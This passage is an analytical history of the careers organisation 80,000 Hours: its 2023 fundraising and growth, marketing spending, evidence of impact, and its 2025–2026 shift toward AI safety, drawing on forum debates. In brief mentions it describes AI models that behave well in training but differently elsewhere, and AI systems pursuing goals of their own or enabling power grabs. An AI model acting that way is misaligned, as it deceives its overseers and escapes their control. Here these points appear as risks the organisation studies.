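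In the comments on the appeal by 80000_Hours and Bowerman, Bowerman explained the programmes' results in different ways. He said the advising team had put more effort into headhunting, contacting promising people and improving the quality of calls. The web team had done more to reach people through videos and the newsletter, but the appeal's chart didn't count the time people spent on those. Some of the new staff worked on internal systems, which would help only later. He found the podcast's growth "more mysterious" and hard to predict. The job board had grown while using less staff time.

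The appeal also pointed to the lag before people change careers. This is a good reason not to expect many more plan changes yet, but it explains much less about advising calls and listening hours, which 80,000 Hours can count as they happen. The argument about quality is hard to check, but users' average rating of their advising calls barely rose, from 5.88 out of 7 in 2022 to 5.91 in 2023.

Another commenter, barkbellowroar, quoted a guess in the March 2023 review that impact per staff member was falling, and asked why expanding the team was still the best strategy. Bowerman replied that growth can have diminishing returns and still add a lot of impact. He believed further investment in 80,000 Hours was well above the cost-effectiveness bar for similar organisations. His logic is sound, but whether the growth was worth paying for depends on how fast the returns were falling, and he gave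 no figure for that. When John Salter asked for evidence, Bowerman said much of the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses that 80,000 Hours couldn't share, so donors without access to it had to take the claim about cost-effectiveness largely on trust.

The December figures were also provisional. 80,000 Hours updated them in March 2024, adjusting its growth figures for changes to the website's cookie banner in 2023. Cookie banners let visitors refuse tracking, so changing one can make an audience appear to shrink or grow when it hasn't. The updated figures show better results for the web team, with engagement hours up 28%, but they still show staff numbers growing faster than most outputs.

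The $1.2 million was for the fifth of the general budget that Open Philanthropy had not agreed to cover. That budget left out paid marketing, which Open Philanthropy was also funding, so Open Philanthropy's share of all spending was probably higher than 80%. barkbellowroar asked why smaller donors should give if Open Philanthropy would keep supporting an organisation that served its aims. Bowerman answered that people who didn't share 80,000 Hours' view of the most pressing problems could reasonably give elsewhere, and suggested Probably Good, a careers service that covers a wider range of causes. 80,000 Hours closed the round in March 2024. In its next appeal, for the year from July 2024, it again had 80% of the money from Open Philanthropy and hoped to raise a larger share from others in future. Open Philanthropy also recommended a general support grant of £4,408,000 (about $5.58 million)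 at some point after an earlier award in January 2023.

### Paid marketing

80,000 Hours first advertised on a large scale in 2022. It spent $2.65 million on marketing that year, up from about $120,000 in 2021, according to *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (Bella, 2023). The largest items were free books for new newsletter subscribers, at $1.04 million, and sponsored mentions by YouTubers and others, at $910,000. About 167,000 people joined the newsletter in 2022, up from 30,000 the year before.

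Bella, who became head of marketing, expected most of these people never to make a high-impact career change. Almost all her measures suggested that they were significantly less interested in the advice than people who had found 80,000 Hours in other ways. She allowed for this in her calculations and still found the spending worthwhile, because enough promising people were also coming in. A month later Mayer wrote that marketing seemed significantly less effective per dollar than the organisation's other work, though not necessarily per member of staff.

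From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results met or exceeded its expectations on average, but an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting particularly promising users at a low enough cost. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and move towards unpaid content, especially video. It kept the book giveaway, which the finding did not affect. The growth in newsletter subscribers in 2023 is weak evidence of impact, because 80,000 Hours later decided that this kind of audience was too expensive to attract.

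### Evidence of career changes

80,000 Hours has published no count of plan changes made in 2023. Its current donations page gives a total only up to the end of 2022, the year of its latest user survey. It estimates that an average plan change is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world. At $200,000 each, about 45 plan changes would match its costs for 2023, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 it believes it had caused by the end of 2022. Both the value of a plan change and the total of 2,000 are 80,000 Hours' own estimates.

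Outside surveys show that 80,000 Hours kept its influence within effective altruism. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved, almost the same share as two years earlier. The share who named it as a major influence on their ability to do good rose from 31% in 2022 to 34%, but the two questions are described differently, so the rise may not be real. Many respondents had joined the movement years before, so the survey is a poor guide to any single year. Open Philanthropy ran its own survey in 2023. It did not publish the results, but it told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had positively influenced the careers of a similar proportion of respondents from 2020 to 2022 as in the previous survey.

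Job placements are easier to trace. Between restarting headhunting in 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 hires that the searches had some effect on, about one for every 20 searches. It knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through the job board in 2024. For its half-year update on late 2025, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The survey also found that the board was sending more weak applicants than in 2024, so a rise in clicks like the one in 2023 doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in good hires.

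## The growing focus on AI from 2023 to 2026

### How strongly to promote AI

Although 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, its staff found it hard to judge how strongly to say so. In the November 2020 review, they listed as a mistake that their most engaged readers thought the organisation focused much more on AI than it did. Earlier that year, Mayer had asked several of these readers what they thought 80,000 Hours' views were, then asked the staff for their actual views. According to 80,000 Hours, the readers overestimated how highly it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. They also overestimated how much of the EA community's labour it wanted to go into AI by a factor of about two.

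The organisation responded with broader lists of problems and career paths, and with a podcast episode in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel raised concerns about EA's focus on AI. It decided against a blunt post saying that most EAs should work on something other than AI, because a similar post about earning to give had influenced readers more than the organisation intended. By July 2022, however, the staff had added a note saying that their recent content had probably underemphasised AI.

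### AI work in 2023

80,000 Hours had sent ten research newsletters about AI by December 2023. It had also made a video on the subject and carried out 48 headhunts for AI-focused roles at 20 organisations. Those headhunts were about half of the year's 98 searches, if 80,000 Hours counted both the same way.

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a career review on whether to work at a leading AI lab. Its *2023 in review* (2024) summarizes the advice that people in these jobs could contribute to harm but might also reduce the risks directly through safety research, governance work or information security. It also recommends a review of AI governance careers in government, research institutes and industry, and describes the work as potentially high-impact, with potentially large downsides.

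The podcast also covered AI. Lennart Heim explained how regulating advanced chips could reduce the risks from AI, and Ajeya Cotra described how models with different motivations could behave alike in training but very differently elsewhere.

AI was still one of several subjects 80,000 Hours covered. In December it told donors that it focused on threats to the long-term future, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Its favourite pieces of the year included an article on war between great powers and interviews about engineered pandemics and alternatives to meat. According to the archive of 80,000 Hours, it was still revising its rankings of factory farming and climate change in October 2024.

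### Why headhunting returned

AI also influenced 80,000 Hours' decision to restart headhunting in 2023. The organisation gives three reasons. Its staff knew more people they could match to vacancies. There were more potentially high-impact jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. The staff had also come to think it more likely that AI would transform the world soon, so they favoured programmes that work quickly. A successful search can put an experienced person in an influential job within months, while a student who reads an article may take years to reach one.

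This reasoning rested more on forecasts than on recent results. As of December 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of about 27 times an employer had hired someone it hadn't been considering before the headhunters suggested them. More than 70% of those hires came from searches between 2018 and 2020, and it was too early to know how the new searches had turned out.

### The worry about the main funder

In the December 2023 fundraising discussion, barkbellowroar also questioned where the organisation's priorities came from. The commenter thought that 80,000 Hours and its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had both become much more longtermist in recent years. Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do. barkbellowroar wanted an EA organisation to study how the switch had affected its ability to attract staff and donors.

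80,000 Hours replied that it had been interested in longtermism for several years before its first grant from Open Philanthropy. That order of events is good evidence that the idea did not come from the funder. It is weaker evidence that 80,000 Hours is independent now, because an organisation that gets most of its money from a like-minded foundation would take a large financial risk if it changed its mind. 80,000 Hours also said that the problems it focused on still needed a lot of talent and that it welcomed competitors. Someone who had helped to set up Probably Good confirmed that 80,000 Hours staff, including Bowerman, had given that project a great deal of help.

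### The argument for narrowing in 2025

80,000 Hours formally changed its strategy on 20 March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

80,000 Hours argued that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. If they do, people will have only limited time to influence it before governments and companies settle the laws and norms. 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people do so. But it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so it decided to put AI safety before other topics.

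The argument for focusing on AI holds even if AGI by 2030 is unlikely, as long as there is a substantial chance of it, the stakes are very high and extra people can make a difference. AI had already topped 80,000 Hours' list of problems for nine years, but the staff now thought it deserved most of the new work because they believed there was less time left.

The announcement cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of when AGI would arrive. In the comments, David Mathers pointed out that a system could meet the question's criteria without being able to replace a typical office worker. It would mainly have to pass tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. He added that 80,000 Hours internally defined AGI as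 a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to Cody Fenwick, the Metaculus forecast had moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years. That is good evidence that AI progress had surprised forecasters, even if the question measures something short of AGI.

### What changed and what stayed

On 4 April Bowerman set out tentative plans for each programme:

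| Programme | Change | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Website | No new articles on subjects unrelated to AI safety | Old articles, with less promotion; career guide as the first stop for new users |
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% over two years | Occasional episodes on other subjects |
| Job board | Higher bar for jobs outside AI; more automated selection in global health, climate and animal welfare | Listings in those fields, though probably fewer |
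| Advising | Higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI | Calls with people considering any of the top problems |
| Headhunting | None | Existing focus on AI roles |

The podcast changed more than these averages suggest. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, said only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI.

Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI to go well, even if it wasn't mainly about AI. Work on pandemics could therefore qualify, since AI might make biological weapons easier to build. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, also counted nuclear security and some work on building the EA movement.

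80000_Hours and Bowerman said the organisation would do "little to no" research into careers unrelated to AI, and accepted that other fields would get less attention. They suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

### The debate

Many commenters supported the decision, including some who thought large EA organisations had been too slow to react to AI. A commenter called Rockwell also found the new direction valuable, but mourned the loss of a trusted adviser for people in many fields. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building its reputation and its place in search results, and smaller projects could not replace those quickly. Rockwell added that if AGI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

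Fenwick replied that the old articles and the career guide would still serve people who doubted the case for AI. He saw the decision as a choice about how to use the existing staff and website, and the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was.

How much this loss matters depends on whether others can fill the gap. Jason, another commenter, argued that they could, because careers advice is not a natural monopoly and Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already existed. But Zachary Robinson, by then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said his organisation lacked the staff to provide a general careers service, although he wanted one to exist. He hoped Probably Good, which had just announced it was restarting its advising, would take on much of the work. Others can probably fill the gap in the long run, as Jason argued, but Rockwell is probably right about the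 first few years.

The change affected university groups immediately. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group had asked students on its introductory course to apply for 80,000 Hours' advising, but would probably stop doing so. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought students were better off knowing where an adviser's opinions led than getting "the mere appearance of openness". He has a point, but a student who wants to work on malaria still needs an adviser who knows the field.

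#### A separate brand for AI

Rockwell and Håkon Harnes asked why 80,000 Hours had not launched the AI work under another name. Arden Koehler, who led the web team, answered that setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time, and the matter was urgent. She added that 80,000 Hours aimed to tell its audience what it considered most pressing, and that its existing site left out information about AI that she thought readers needed. She was only slightly against a second website.

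Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, gave a good reason to keep the broad brand even if the only goal were to help with AI. He had found 80,000 Hours while searching for ways to do good through work, and believed he would have skipped a site about AI. Reading on had persuaded him to prioritise existential risk, and the largest part of his donations the previous year went to AI. This is one person's experience, but it is possible to test whether others respond the same way. Koehler said 80,000 Hours would keep its broad branding but make its focus on AI much clearer, and would try different framings in user interviews and randomised tests.

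On the other side, the commenter calebp made the practical argument that if the organisation kept a broad mission its senior staff no longer believed in, most of them might leave to work on AI elsewhere. The brand would then lose the people who had made it valuable.

#### Doubts about the top cause

zdgroff worked on AI full-time and agreed that it was probably the most pressing problem, but still thought the decision was wrong. He argued that central EA organisations should not commit themselves to one cause when the ranking is so uncertain. Putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, and perhaps a willingness to let small chances of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else, which philosophers call fanaticism. He also noted that shorter timelines do not by themselves make AGI more dangerous. And by his account of the EA Survey, about 30% of EAs say they would not have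 joined had the movement not focused on their top cause.

Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to prioritise without fanaticism, though doing so might require some concern for future people. She accepted that the organisation might reach fewer people, but thought this was worth it because careers differ so much in impact and readers deserved to know what the staff believed. Her answer on fanaticism is reasonable if the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny. It doesn't fully address zdgroff's worry about depending on one judgement, since the staff could be wrong about the risk or about how much career changes can reduce it.

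#### Credibility if progress slows

Harnes also asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. Koehler conceded that it might suffer. She wrote that this outcome would be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world, and that she would still be glad the organisation had shared its uncertain views. Another commenter, SiebeRozendal, observed that people who raise this risk rarely mention the credit the organisation would earn if it proved right.

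untanglerfish suggested a safeguard: 80,000 Hours could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. The announcement said only that the organisation planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. A public threshold would have been more useful, because after years of hiring and building for one purpose, staff have strong reasons to explain away disappointing evidence.

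#### The complaint that the change was too mild

Geoffrey Miller criticized the strategy from the opposite side. He saw no credible way to make AGI safe in the time available, and thought 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging young EAs to join AI companies, where they made the AI race look more respectable without slowing it. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a halt. Koehler said that working out how to achieve a pause would fall within the new focus, but she was more hopeful than Miller about AGI going well and less hopeful that the world would stop developing it. Their disagreement matters for the 2023 career review because, if safety staff cannot change what AI companies do, the possible benefits it describes largely disappear while the harms remain.

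### The strategy in practice

80,000 Hours acted on the plan quickly, revising its list of problems in June 2025 and adding profiles of catastrophic AI misuse, AI-enabled power grabs, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work. It also became more selective about whom it advised, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and its advisers began approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety.

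Its biggest public success has been in video. It launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel hosted by Aric Floyd, on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. By May 2026 the film had more than 10 million views, according to Koehler. A second film, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had more than 3 million views and a Webby award. In effect, 80,000 Hours gave its AI videos the separate brand that critics had wanted for the whole AI programme. The channel's effect on careers is less clear, and in September 2025 the organisation had not decided how to measure the programme. It had also warned that the podcast's YouTube audience might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

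By September 2025, 80,000 Hours staff had built a headhunting tool that used large language models to search for candidates. A search that had taken two to five hours of human work could now take as little as five minutes. Within months, staff shifted development back towards searches that a person runs with AI's help. 80,000 Hours explains that a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones, and that this work would also improve the automated tool.

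In *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis describes how, by summer 2026, an AI system was drafting lists of candidates from a database of more than 16,000 people for a headhunter to refine. The team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, nearly twice as many as in all of 2023, and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. But roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the database, so 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to find more candidates.

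The organisation also wanted to grow faster. It had reached 50 staff. In May 2026 a forum reader asked why it was not larger after 15 years, and a staff member answered that failing to grow sooner was probably a mistake, blaming excessive caution in hiring and the changes of chief executive. Donors had questioned in 2023 whether the team was growing too fast for its results, and the staff member gave no new figures to settle that.

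### The case for AI in 2026

80,000 Hours has since become less definite about dates. Until January 2026, the web version of its announcement *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to AGI by 2030, but it now refers to AGI "within the next decade". The organisation explains in a footnote that it still considers 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above half.

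In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours uses a later date still. The case for AI there has five parts:

1. AI systems will probably be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner.
2. Such systems could change the world faster than people can prepare for, for example by making coups easier or by pursuing goals of their own.
3. Humanity could go extinct or lose control of its future.
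4. Only a few thousand people work on the problem.
5. People can still shape the laws, norms and institutions around AI.

According to a footnote, the 2040 date is deliberately conservative, to keep the document from going out of date, and is not the organisation's current forecast. The argument for working on AI is stronger because it does not depend on a 2030 date. However, the later date is a weaker reason to give up research on other careers, because an organisation with 14 years to prepare could do some of both.

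The strategy's main concerns are power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. 80,000 Hours still calls itself "cause-neutral", meaning it would change its focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. It counts language models that serve its readers as part of its audience, since many people now get careers advice from a chatbot. It also offers its own chatbot free to anyone.

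The website covers more topics than the strategy. In late 2026 its menu still listed pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems. It also listed nine career paths focused on AI and eight others, including nuclear security, earning to give and founding new organisations.

The organisation's advice to individuals also allows for slower AI progress. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, a host of the podcast, Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official can have a large effect immediately, whereas a new graduate may do more good by building skills first.

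80,000 Hours has begun to address people who won't change careers. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published on 25 November 2026, Wiblin (2026) proposed seven projects for members of the public. He wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat it as a top priority when they deal with politicians. He argued that the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if it made the issue a top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the necessary machines are expensive and complex. This is much closer to Miller's position than Koehler's 2025 reply to him was, though Wiblin was writing under his own name.
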